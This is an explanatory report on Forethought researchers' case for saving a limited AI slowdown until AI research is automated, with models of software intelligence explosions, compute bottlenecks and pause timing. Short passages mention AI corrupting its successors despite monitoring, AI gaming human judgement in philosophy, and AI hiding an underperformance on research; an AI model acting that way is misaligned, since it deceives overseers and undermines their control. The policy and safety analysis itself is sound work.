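# Forethought's case for saving an AI slowdown until AI research is automated

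## What Forethought proposes, and who argues for it

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) already use AI systems to help with the work, and those systems may one day do nearly all of it. Governments, companies and campaigners disagree about whether to slow AI development, and for how long. Several researchers at Forethought, a small nonprofit, have focused mainly on when to slow it. They argue that a slowdown matters most once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, because progress could then become too fast for people and institutions to follow.

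In its strongest form, the claim is that if the world will tolerate only a limited amount of delay, say one year in total, most of it should go to the period in which AI takes over most AI research labour and progress may begin to speed up sharply (the onset), and to the time after it. The claim does not specify how much delay is worth having, and it does not imply that earlier delay is worthless. Tom Davidson comes closest to stating it outright. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Davidson described a habit of thinking that "we've got limited chips to spend on pausing" and asking when best to spend them. Someone who believes that an early pause would make the world tolerate more delay in total can accept this reasoning and still want to pause today.

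Forethought describes itself on its home page as a research nonprofit focused on the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. William MacAskill and Davidson founded it in 2024 with Max Dalton and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. MacAskill taught moral philosophy at Oxford, wrote *What We Owe The Future* and co-founded several organisations in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Davidson has written a series of reports on when advanced AI will arrive, how suddenly, and how a small group might use it to seize power. Fin Moorhouse wrote two essays with MacAskill in *Better Futures*, a 2025 series on improving the futures in which humanity survives. Forethought has no agreed position, so each argument below is the view of the person who made it.

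### The terms of the argument

AI R&D automation means AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. Compute is the hardware that developers use to train, run and experiment on AI models. Developers can improve AI by adding compute or by improving software, which includes training algorithms, prompting, and "scaffolding", the surrounding programs that let a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Software improvements are harder to hold back because they can run on chips a company already owns, while making new chips requires factories and years of construction.

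The software feedback loop is the possibility that better AI software does more AI research, which produces better AI software, without needing more chips. According to MacAskill, who posts on the forum LessWrong as wdmacaskill, progress accelerates for a time (a software intelligence explosion) if doubling the cognitive effort more than doubles the output once AI has automated AI R&D. Otherwise, automation brings a one-off gain.

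Davidson illustrated the threshold with a toy example in a talk at the AI company Anthropic in September 2023. A single AI researcher takes three months to write three papers, and the findings let the same chips run two copies of it. The next doubling is harder and takes four papers, but the two copies write two papers a month, so they finish in two months and progress speeds up. If the second doubling took eight papers, they would need four months and progress would slow down. At six papers, they would need three months and the pace would stay the same. Progress therefore accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice the effort of the one before.

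A pause stops frontier AI development completely for a time, while a slowdown lets it continue at a deliberately lower speed. A year of delay could come from stopping for a year or from spreading two years of work over three. In the forum comments, Davidson leaned towards a slowdown over a pause that caused the same total delay. Developers could then keep working on alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, as new problems arose. During a pause they would have only the systems they had already built. In 2026, after a public letter used the word "pacing", it entered policy debate as a term for deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI development. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted a commenter who thought that talking about a speed limit avoids some of the trouble with a pause, but who had no idea how anyone would measure the speed.

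### How it differs from its neighbours

People who want to pause now share much of the worry but disagree about when to pause. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Michael Dickens, 2026) lists two reasons people give for waiting, which are that AI will not be catastrophically dangerous before it reaches human level and that human-level AI will help with safety research. Dickens counts an AI as human-level if it can do most jobs as well as skilled people. The start of AI R&D automation is a narrower marker and could come sooner, since Davidson expected in 2023 that AI might transform AI research before other fields. A government that waited for AI to match people at most jobs might therefore miss the period Davidson cares about. Still, the two camps may differ little in practice. Dickens concedes that by the time politicians agree to a pause, "as soon as possible" might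 already mean human level.

Opponents of any deliberate slowdown are further from Forethought's position. MacAskill does not object in principle to slowing AI and wrote on LessWrong that it would be "extremely valuable to have the option" in the future.

A halt that ends only when someone proves that advanced AI is safe would not need to be rationed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come close to this position in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a worldwide ban on building superhuman AI. Rationing a slowdown makes sense only to someone who thinks the danger is serious but reducible. MacAskill, who has put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 1–10%, replied that the book gave no good reason to think that only a global moratorium would make a meaningful difference. MacAskill argued that work done now could help, and so could work done later with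 the help of AI close to human ability.

### From a 2023 talk to the notes of 2026

Davidson gave the Anthropic talk while working at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. The talk was about the arrival of AI that could do all the cognitive work of researchers at AI companies. Davidson saw a real possibility that software progress would then run ten times as fast as in 2023. Epoch, a group that tracks AI trends, had found that training algorithms were becoming more efficient by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. At ten times that rate, efficiency would improve by four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000, in a single year. Davidson compared this to going from GPT-2 almost to GPT-4, two OpenAI models released about four years apart, but starting from AI that already matched the best human researchers.

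Davidson worried that several dangers would coincide. The acceleration would come just as AI systems might gain extreme abilities, such as designing new kinds of weapon. Methods of control might fail at the same time, because humans could no longer understand what the systems were doing. Competition would make caution harder. A company can estimate how much compute a rival is about to get, but it cannot see how fast the rival's software is improving, so it may race out of fear. Davidson therefore wanted companies to move "very cautiously and plausibly very slowly" around the time of full automation.

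The talk turned this into a rule with two triggers. A company should stop if it made three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020–2023 rate, in less than 18 months. It should also stop if its AI could do a wide range of difficult AI research tasks on its own. The first trigger suits a gradual acceleration, which Davidson thought more likely. It would fire once the pace of progress had doubled, well before a tenfold increase. The second guards against a sudden jump from one model to the next.

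A company could carry on past either trigger if it had protective measures in place:

- approval of very high-stakes decisions by a trusted outside body;
- security strong enough to keep a hostile state from stealing the model;
- alignment work, isolation and monitoring good enough to stop an AI from corrupting its successors;
- a commitment to put AI labour into reducing risk;
- better measurement of how fast progress was accelerating;
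- a stated speed limit, open to outside criticism.

Davidson proposed no figure for the speed limit but doubted that any company was ready for tenfold progress.

In the talk, Davidson called for a conditional pause, under which a well-prepared company would never have had to stop. He did not compare a pause in 2023 with a later one. He thought the danger would come at full automation, but the idea of saving a slowdown until then came afterwards.

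In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argued that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To show how this would affect decisions, they imagined the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. In an equivalent scenario, technology advances at its historical pace, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The problem in both versions is that human thought, negotiation and electoral calendars do not keep pace with technology.

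This gives a reason to want more time during the acceleration, but MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly called for preparation. They argued that rapid progress would bring distinctive problems, not that it would be worse than ordinary progress. Their introduction gives six examples of preparation, including spreading data centres across democratic countries, building AI tools for collective decisions, and starting early on law for digital minds and resources in space. Slowing AI down is not among the six, but is discussed briefly later in the paper as one proposal among many.

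Their forecast also does not depend on the software feedback loop. In the forum post announcing the paper, Moorhouse and MacAskill said they would expect very rapid technological development without the loop, even if growth in compute stopped soon and algorithms improved more slowly.

The same month, Daniel Eth and Davidson published *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which Forethought features among its main research. They argued that AI systems able to run the whole cycle of AI development could set off runaway progress without any additional chips. In their reading, the evidence suggests that this feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. They examined two obstacles, the months it takes to train a model from scratch and the compute that experiments need, and found possible ways around both. This matters for timing a slowdown because progress that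 needs no new hardware could arrive with little outward warning and leave institutions very little time to react.

In January 2026 MacAskill published a series of notes on international projects to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking). One of them, *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* (MacAskill, 2026), proposes that once a panel of experts confirms that AI has crossed an agreed threshold, the United States should pause frontier development for one month and call an international convention. This would delay development only after a signal that the intelligence explosion is starting, though the pause is short and meant to get negotiations started. The series appears to have been provisional. Other titles on LessWrong include "Thoughts on AGI and world government" and "My favourite version of an international AGI project",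 and MacAskill labelled at least one of the 2026 notes as work in progress that he did not plan to pursue.

### How firmly each author holds the view

In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a participant was surprised that MacAskill wanted a pause only after human-level AI, and asked whether Moorhouse agreed. The participant argued that pausing immediately would give people time to work out how to make the first human-level AIs good moral and philosophical advisers. Moorhouse answered many other questions in the thread, but Davidson replied to this one. Moorhouse's support for the timing claim is therefore limited to the short passage in the 2025 paper.

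Davidson's answer, written by May 2026, is the clearest commitment from any of the three. Davidson would choose an international pause in two years over one now, expecting the later pause to do much more good because AI could by then help with the problems the pause was meant to solve. The participant then asked why there could be only one pause, since an early one might build the institutions and precedent for another. Davidson accepted that this could happen, but said an early pause that produced nothing concrete might also make people less willing to try again. Davidson thought that almost nothing useful would have come from pausing shortly after GPT-4's release in 2023.

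Davidson called these thoughts about timing "v tentative" and took seriously a point from Holly Elmore, who campaigns for pausing now, that quibbling over the exact date could do harm if it made any pause less likely. Davidson supports efforts to bring a pause closer and would rather live in a world on the verge of an international pause than in the actual world. Preferring a later pause to an early one is no reason to oppose an early pause if that is the only one on offer.

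In LessWrong comments, MacAskill calls massive acceleration "*the* key challenge" and says that how the intelligence explosion happens and who governs it matter far more than when it happens. MacAskill is much less sure whether to slow AI now, admitting to flip-flopping with a slight lean towards speeding it up. The argument for speeding up is that an earlier explosion would start with less compute in the world, so a software-driven surge would reach its limits sooner and the whole process would take longer. Society would also recognise the danger earlier and invest more in alignment. This goes beyond the claim that a slowdown should be rationed. If MacAskill's lean is right, delay before the explosion does slight harm, so nothing is lost by saving the slowdown for later.

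None of the three appears to have returned to the subject at length since. Forethought's *Follow our research* page lists podcast episodes from July to September 2026 on data centres in space, liberalism, and handing important decisions to AI. In one of them, Davidson and MacAskill asked whether large donors should save their money for the intelligence explosion, which is much the same question applied to money instead of time. In early November, two posts in Forethought's newsletter covered American dominance in space launch and AI models that keep improving when they get more compute for a single task.

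## How fast AI would improve once it does its own research

Saving a slowdown until AI research is automated makes sense only if progress would be much faster after that point than before it. Automation would speed up progress immediately by adding an enormous amount of research labour, and the software feedback loop might then keep accelerating it.

The initial jump is the less disputed part. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) points out that training a frontier model takes vastly more compute than running a copy of it. A company that could train such a model in early 2025 could probably have used the same chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies, and Eth and Davidson expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. The first AI researchers might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's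 thought. Ten million of them would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, but more efficient versions would soon follow. Eth and Davidson estimated that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months, and their rough guess was that automation would cut this to a month or two.

Once AI does its own research, how fast it improves depends on the returns to software research, r. This is the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort ever put into the field doubles. Software has "doubled" when its improvement raises AI's research output as much as running twice as many copies would, so r includes improvements that make systems smarter as well as those that let them run on less compute.

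Each doubling of software takes 1/r doublings of cumulative effort, which multiplies the total by 2^(1/r). Each software doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the AI workforce has doubled in the meantime, so the time needed is multiplied by 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1). In Davidson's toy example, progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

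The table shows this for a first doubling that takes 30 days, close to the one month that Eth and Davidson use for illustration. The simplifying assumptions are that research labour grows at exactly the same rate as software, compute never limits progress, r stays constant, and twice as many researchers always do twice as much work.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First five doublings (32-fold gain) | Next five doublings (another 32-fold) |
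|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 84 days | 15 days |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 121 days | 68 days |
| 1 | 1.00 | 150 days | 150 days |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 296 days | 3.6 years |

The value of r affects early progress much less than later progress. The first 32-fold gain takes under three months at r = 2 and under ten months at r = 0.7, but the next 32-fold gain takes about two weeks at r = 2 and more than three years at r = 0.7. Eth and Davidson estimate very roughly that AI capacity was growing 64-fold a year in 2025, from software and hardware together. So even at r = 0.7, where progress slows over time, the first year would bring something like an ordinary year of progress without any new chips, and it would start from AI that can already do all of AI research.

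If r stayed at 2, the doublings would shrink so fast that infinitely many would fit into about 102 days. Nobody expects this, because r must fall towards zero as software approaches the limits of fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson think those limits are far away. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest training runs in early 2025 were already close to 10^26. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be a gain of nearly a hundredfold, and the first fully automated AI researchers would probably need still larger training runs. Eth and Davidson add that the sooner automation comes, the less r will have fallen and the more likely an explosion becomes, which is in tension with MacAskill's hope that an earlier explosion would be gentler.

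Training time would also slow progress. If every new generation of AI needs months of training, even a million researchers have to wait for it. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If the first run took two months and each later one took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each took 75% as long, they would fit into eight months. On these figures, training time would delay an explosion by months, or perhaps a year or two, without preventing it. But efficiency gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to improve models, and Eth and Davidson accept that r might not stay above 1 as a result.

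### Estimating r

Nobody can yet measure r for a fully automated workforce, so Eth and Davidson estimated it from human research, by counting how many times software doubled in efficiency while the cumulative effort behind it doubled. Their best data came from Epoch's study of image recognition from 2012 to 2022, which used the number of people publishing in the field as a stand-in for research effort. Epoch's median estimate was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, with linear programming at 1.1. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, cautions that frequent measurements of software progress are rare.

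Eth and Davidson then adjusted these figures upwards. Better scaffolding and fine-tuning multiply the gains from better training, which might as much as double r. Efficiency figures also miss much of the gain from new AI capabilities, and counting it might plausibly double r again. This gave a best guess of about 1 to 4. But this progress happened while researchers' supply of chips was growing, so Eth and Davidson cut the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware. They somewhat reluctantly put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30–60%, assuming that hardware stopped growing at full automation and nobody stepped in to slow progress.

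Much of this depends on the two upward adjustments. Without them, halving Epoch's figure of 1.4 to account for fixed hardware gives an r of 0.7, which is the fading case in the table. With both at full strength, r is 2.8. The second adjustment is closer to a guess, but the first has some support, because Anthropic has informally estimated that improvements made after initial training add about as much each year as better training algorithms do.

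### Whether compute would hold the researchers back

The correction for fixed hardware is also the part critics dispute most. AI research depends on experiments, which need chips, so a much larger workforce sharing the same chips might spend most of its time waiting for results.

Researchers at Epoch gave this objection a precise form, which Davidson set out and answered in a research note, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It borrows a formula that economists use for production from labour and capital. Here L is AI research labour, K is compute and Y is the pace of software progress, all set to 1 today:

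Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, labour can make up for missing compute only up to a point. As labour L grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero, so progress can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times its present speed. Epoch cited an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to ρ = −0.4, which gives a cap of about six times. Estimates from across the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which give caps from about 2 to 100 times. With a cap of six, there could be a burst of progress, but it would fade as new discoveries kept getting harder.

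Davidson doubts that estimates of ρ from factories apply to AI research. Economists usually estimate ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also study the effect of adding workers rather than making them cleverer. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company became as good as its best researcher. Their median answer was six times faster. He also thinks the caps on the speed of progress, such as ten times today's speed, are implausibly low, because trillions of superintelligent researchers could design better experiments and abandon failing ones early. From this he infers that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, a range in which compute does little to limit progress until AI labour has grown about 100,000-fold.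 This inference assumes much of what is in dispute, and Davidson admits that a sceptic could accept the low cap.

Davidson's argument that the scarce input is experiments, not chips, is stronger. When AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative. The number of those the world could run fell in the decade before Davidson wrote, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips. If they were the bottleneck, progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did.

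Davidson tentatively put the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%, defining an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) in under a year on existing hardware. In his paper with Eth, any sustained acceleration would count, which is a lower bar, so the two probabilities cannot be compared directly.

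Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch, raised a different difficulty in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), one that applies even when ρ is 0 and there is no cap. They estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of what AI companies spend on research. Under standard economic assumptions, doubling the researchers while the chips stay fixed would then raise total research input by only about 26%, so the measured r has to be divided by three for an explosion driven by labour alone. Their central estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models were all above 1, with wide uncertainty, and the correction brings them all below 1. A separate calculation from OpenAI's staff numbers and compute spending gives about 0.96 before the correction and 0.3 after it. At that value, each doubling would take more than four times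 as long as the last, so the acceleration would end almost immediately.

This is hard to reconcile with Davidson's remark that returns are "comfortably good enough" for an explosion if ρ is 0. Dividing Eth and Davidson's unadjusted range of 1 to 4 by three gives roughly 0.3 to 1.3, most of which lies below the threshold. But the correction assumes a fixed supply of experiments. If the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as software improves, both inputs grow and the correction no longer applies. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether researchers can keep learning from small experiments what will work in the largest models.

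Existing data have not settled whether labour can replace compute in AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) analysed data from four AI companies using two models. Labour could replace compute in one model, but each needed the other in the second. Ho and Whitfill want to test the question directly, for instance by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much each group discovers.

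In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the most recent attempt to measure the loop, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI is already improving itself strongly enough for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. They estimate that the return to research, counting both compute and labour as inputs, is about 1. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points. If each point made AI research 15% more productive, those points would roughly double its productivity, which is just enough to keep progress from slowing. Reported gains since coding agents arrived suggest about 9% per point, so the loop does not yet sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger. They call the calculation very rough. It also describes companies where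 humans still do much of the research, so it cannot show how strong the loop would be after full automation.

They also consider an acceleration that stays narrow. AI might improve quickly at easily checked work, such as optimising algorithms, while its usefulness elsewhere grows at the old rate. Or it might speed up only some parts of model development, until the other parts limit overall progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes a similar limit on the labour side. In its model, research consists of interdependent tasks, so the tasks only humans can do restrict the rest until AI can do them too. In either case, the acceleration could start in spurts, making it harder to say when a slowdown should begin.

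### Why speed matters even without the loop

The case for slowing down also depends on fast progress being more dangerous than the same progress spread over a longer time. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it is, because human decisions would lag behind technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines a century of events happening ten times faster. The first atomic test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the world would have more than one nuclear close call a year. The most telling example is the Cuban missile crisis, which would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if the Americans had had to decide within 24 hours, their course "would have been quite different and filled with far more risks".

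MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that good AI advisers might reduce the lag, but they think institutions would still have too little time to learn from their mistakes.

Their forecast doesn't depend on the feedback loop, because AI research effort is already growing fast. They estimated in 2025 that the cost of running AI at a given level of ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the compute available to run it was growing 2.5-fold. Together these trends would let the research effort of AI systems grow at least 25-fold a year, against about 4% for human researchers. This difference has little effect on total research effort while AI does a small share of the world's research. Once AI contributes as much as humans do, total effort starts to grow at close to the AI rate.

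MacAskill and Moorhouse then considered a much more cautious scenario, with no software feedback loop and no further growth in training runs. AI research effort still grew fivefold a year for ten years, or about ten million-fold in total. They estimate that a 10,000-fold increase would be enough to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. That figure includes a tenfold allowance for laboratory work and other tasks that more thinking would not speed up. The allowance is a guess, and drug trials or factory building might well need a larger one.

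This acceleration would differ from a software intelligence explosion. Even in the cautious scenario, the compute for running AI doubles every year, so outsiders could see the acceleration coming and governments could slow it by restricting chips. It would also take years, whereas a software explosion might take months.

### What follows for timing if r is below 1

Eth and Davidson warn that freezing hardware might not be enough to pause AI progress around the time of full automation. Even if r were below 1, software alone could bring a year or so of progress at roughly today's rate, and a faster start would bring more. For example, if the first doubling took three days and r were 0.9, the first year would contain about five years of progress at the 2025 rate, the second about one and a half, and the third about one.

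If r is below 1, progress is fastest at the start, so a limited slowdown would reduce the pace most in the first months after full automation and could be relaxed later as progress slowed by itself. If r is above 1, the most dangerous speeds come later, but each doubling leaves less time to react than the one before. At r = 2, a government that waited through the first five doublings in the table would have 15 days before the next five were over. Eth and Davidson suggest that policy could aim for a steady rate of progress between these two cases, tightening limits when AI accelerates and easing them when it slows. They compare this to the COVID pandemic, when many countries kept the virus's reproduction number near 1 by imposing and lifting lockdowns.

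If r is nearer 0.3, the argument from speed is much weaker. Automation would bring a single jump, after which progress would again depend mainly on the supply of chips. A year of delay when automation begins might still help people adjust to the jump, but there would be no runaway process to hold back. Someone who wanted to save the whole slowdown for that year would need another reason, such as the help that more capable AI could give during the slowdown.

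If the software loop is weak, the fastest progress could come later. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* distinguishes two further loops, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more of them. Both would take longer to start than the software loop, because new designs have to be manufactured. If these loops drove the fastest progress, it might come years after AI took over AI research. A government that had already used all the delay it could manage when AI research was first automated would then be unable to slow that later period.

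## When a limited amount of delay does the most good

The case for saving a slowdown until AI does its own research has four premises: delay is scarce, a month of it achieves more when progress is faster, AI that can help makes the time more productive, and an early pause without visible results could discredit later ones. MacAskill has done most to develop the premise about speed. The other three appear in Davidson's forum comments.

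Davidson treated delay as scarce because irresponsible developers could catch up and because people alive today want to survive. If advanced AI would speed up medicine, each month of delay means some people die of diseases it would have helped to cure. The number of deaths is about the same whether the month comes early or late, since the cures arrive a month later either way. People's wish to survive is therefore a reason to keep the total delay short, but it has little bearing on when to use that delay.

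Rivals matter more for timing, at least when one country or company acts alone. A developer with a six-month lead can stop for about six months before losing it, so stopping early leaves it no lead to use later. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a leading power could build up a large lead and use it to stabilise the period of fastest change. But Davidson was comparing international pauses, in which the main rivals would stop too. In another forum debate in 2026, a commenter said that "we can only pause for a few months" sounds like a claim about a country pausing alone, and that they knew of nobody who thought an international pause was feasible but could last only months. Political patience and any country outside the agreement would limit an international pause, and both are harder to estimate than how far behind a rival is.

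### What a month buys at different speeds

A delay of a given length slows AI progress more when progress is fast, as an example with invented numbers (not Forethought's) shows. Suppose automation would fit three years of ordinary progress into six months, so that AI improved at six times its normal pace. Adding six months to that period would spread the same progress over a year and cut the pace to three times normal. If governments instead used the six months of delay during the three ordinary years before automation, three years of progress would take three and a half years, and the pace would fall only to 0.86 times normal.

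MacAskill suggested in a forum exchange with Wei Dai, who writes about philosophical problems in AI safety, that the value of a slowdown grows with the logarithm of the length of the software intelligence explosion, or levels off even faster. If the growth is logarithmic, stretching the explosion from six months to a year would do as much good as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and would be far easier to achieve. In the invented example, the late six months would be worth about 4.5 times as much as the early six. That comparison goes beyond MacAskill's claim, which covers only the length of the explosion and not the years before it.

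The example also assumes that the benefit of a delay depends on how much happens in each month. That is true of reacting to events, such as testing a new model before the next one arrives or deciding how to respond to a new weapon, but less true of preparing for them. If a treaty takes two years to negotiate, six more months help the negotiators equally whether AI is improving quickly or slowly, and they would rather have those months before the danger than during it. The argument from speed is therefore strongest for problems that nobody can work on until they appear.

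### Whether short delays achieve much

Dai doubted that a short delay would achieve enough, whenever it happened, because some problems might need a pause of several decades. Deciding how to treat AI systems may require an understanding of consciousness, and protecting people from AI persuasion may require a theory of what makes philosophical reasoning good, which Dai calls metaphilosophy. The economics of advanced AI might also favour concentrated power so strongly that no good remedy exists.

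MacAskill replied that the aim should be to improve the expected outcome, not to bring every risk down to an acceptable level. Most research has diminishing returns, and once people have fully solved a problem, more time adds nothing. He also expected short pauses to leave fewer people taken by surprise and to help society reach "viatopia", his word for a state from which it could steer towards a very good future.

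Dai answered with reasons why later years of a pause might be worth more than earlier ones. The most precise is that a good future may depend on solving all of several problems. In Dai's formula, the chance of solving one problem after a delay of x is 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10). Dai compared this with its fourth power, the chance of solving all four of four such problems if they are independent. The table assumes x is in years and adds a column for ten problems, which Dai did not calculate.

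| Years of delay | One problem solved | All four solved | All ten solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 75% | 32% | 6% |
| 20 | 88% | 59% | 26% |
| 30 | 94% | 77% | 52% |

With four problems, the second decade of delay adds slightly more than the first, but short delays still do a lot of good. The first year adds almost two percentage points, compared with about three for the best single year. With ten problems, the first decade achieves little and the second adds about 20 points. So Dai's objection holds only if there are many problems and partial success is worth almost nothing. MacAskill would dispute the second condition, since solving six problems out of ten is presumably better than solving five.

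Dai's other two reasons don't depend on the length of the list. A pause of decades might allow time for enhancing human intelligence, with each new generation working faster than the last. Humanity might also need to reach a certain level of understanding before it can choose the right policy on AI, in which case the last bit of effort before that point would be enormously valuable.

If MacAskill is right about the curve and only one year of delay is possible, that year should go where the explosion would otherwise be shortest. But if Dai is right, one year is too little whenever it comes, and it makes more sense to ask how to bring about a pause of decades. There would be much less reason to hold off on that pause until AI research was automated, because the available delay would no longer be so short.

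### Whether AI would help

Davidson's preference for a later pause depends most on what AI could do during it. He and Dai discussed this in a thread for the *Better Futures* series, announced on 20 April (Tremlett 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week*). Dai had listed things people could do during an immediate pause: work on metaphilosophy, spread the series' ideas, persuade AI companies to consider building AIs that are uncertain about morality and want to do whatever is actually good, and look for ways to make such AIs safe. Davidson thought a pause would help more with these tasks, "plausibly by 10x", if AI was already capable enough to contribute significantly. The tenfold figure is a guess about only the tasks on Dai's list, and AI might add much less to work that depends on human agreement.

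Dai replied that AI might be worst at philosophy and long-term strategy, because training needs either huge amounts of data or feedback that is quick and easy to get, and these fields offer neither. A later pause could therefore come after AI had greatly sped up mathematics, coding and the manipulation of people, but not the thinking needed to handle the results. AI could even slow philosophy down if it became better at producing convincing arguments than correct ones.

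Davidson expected AI to speed up philosophy and strategy less than mathematics or coding, but more than science and technology, because philosophy needs only thought and doesn't have to wait for experiments. Davidson granted that an AI unable to do philosophy well would not speed it up at all, but thought that AI systems had been fairly good at it so far. In the exchange with MacAskill, Dai also found it plausible that AI could accelerate philosophy and strategy more than science, for the same reason. They disagree mainly about whether anyone could tell good AI philosophy from bad. In 2026 AI systems solved a series of open problems in mathematics, where a computer can check the proof, but philosophers have no such check.

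People may not be able to supervise AI well on philosophical questions. Dai described a philosophical debate as a tree of arguments, counterarguments and replies that grows exponentially. Philosophers who have read the same branches still reach different conclusions. AI could extend the tree until nobody had time to read it, and people might then let the AI decide. MacAskill wanted people to train AI systems for philosophical problems and build scaffolding around them, so that useful help would arrive months earlier. Dai warned that this could backfire, because human judgement is the only available measure of success and it might be easier for AI systems to game that judgement than to make progress.

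An AI capable of such work might still do it less well than it could. A moderate shortfall would not overturn Davidson's estimate. Even if AI labour accounted for all of a tenfold advantage and produced half as much as expected, the later pause would be worth about five times as much as the early one. A hidden shortfall would be more worrying, because people might spend a scarce year relying on research that was worse than it looked.

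The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so a company that had paused there would have had no sign of the problem. This favours a slowdown over a pause, and it fits Davidson's view that developers learn more about alignment if they can keep working on problems as they arise. It also means the help people are waiting for may come with faults they cannot study in advance.

### One pause or several

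Dai asked Davidson why the world should get only one pause. Dai argued that, besides setting a precedent, an early pause could leave later AI systems better aligned and more useful for important problems. Davidson worried that a fruitless early pause would discourage people from trying again.

Neither put a number on the effect, but this report's own simple arithmetic shows how much it matters. Suppose an early pause is worth 1 by itself and a later one is worth 10, in line with Davidson's guess, and the early pause changes the probability of the later one by d. The early pause's total value is then 1 + 10d. If it raises the chance of a later pause by 20 percentage points, its total value is 3, most of which comes from the later pause. If it lowers the chance by 20 points, its total value is −1, so it does more harm than good. It breaks even if it lowers the chance by 10 points.

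Even if an early pause would rule out a later one because people will tolerate only one, the early pause is the better choice when the later one had less than a 10% chance of happening. Davidson compares an international pause now with one in two years as if both were certain to happen, which is why the later one comes out so far ahead.

Katja Grace, a researcher known for surveys of AI experts, argued in a mid-2026 essay for pausing as soon as possible. Many people think a pause is impossible, which Grace considers a major obstacle to their support. If they saw one happen, they would learn that institutions can control the course of technology, and they might demand more. Grace also argued that nobody should be trying the most important action in the world for the first time when it matters. If Grace is right, d would be positive in the calculation.

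Some readers were less sure. One said that many people seemed to judge COVID restrictions more harshly after the pandemic than before. Others replied that an AI pause would barely disturb most people's lives, so it would not create the same resentment. Another reader thought an early pause was about as likely to raise the chance of a later one as to lower it. If the two possible effects are the same size, they cancel out, and the early pause keeps its value of 1.

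Grace's most direct challenge to waiting is that halting AI development takes time, and AI keeps getting more dangerous while people arrange the halt. People also can't tell how dangerous a new model is, so by the time they feel confident that AI is dangerous, it will be very late to start halting it.

Acceleration makes delay more valuable after automation begins, but it also means that more progress happens while a slowdown is being arranged. In the invented example, if arranging one took three months after automation began, 18 months' worth of ordinary progress would happen first. Before automation, the same three months would bring only three months' worth. The six extra months would then all fall in the second half of the explosion, cutting its pace from six times normal to two, but the first half would pass at full speed.

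How long stopping takes depends on who has to agree. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and some of Grace's readers took this as a sign that a government can act quickly. But the order restricted the use of those models, and Anthropic could still develop new ones. An agreement with China would take longer, because each side would need a way to check that the other had stopped. Dickens endorsed Grace's case and added that a pause at human level would be harder to carry out than an immediate one. But governments could negotiate and build ways of checking compliance without slowing AI, so someone who wants to save the slowdown for later can still accept Grace's point about preparation.

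### Starting the explosion earlier

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest starting the explosion earlier, so that it lasts longer and its fastest period is less extreme. Faster progress on algorithms now would leave less room for software to improve later, so the feedback loop would run into limits on compute sooner. People would also have good AI advice for longer before they faced the hardest decisions.

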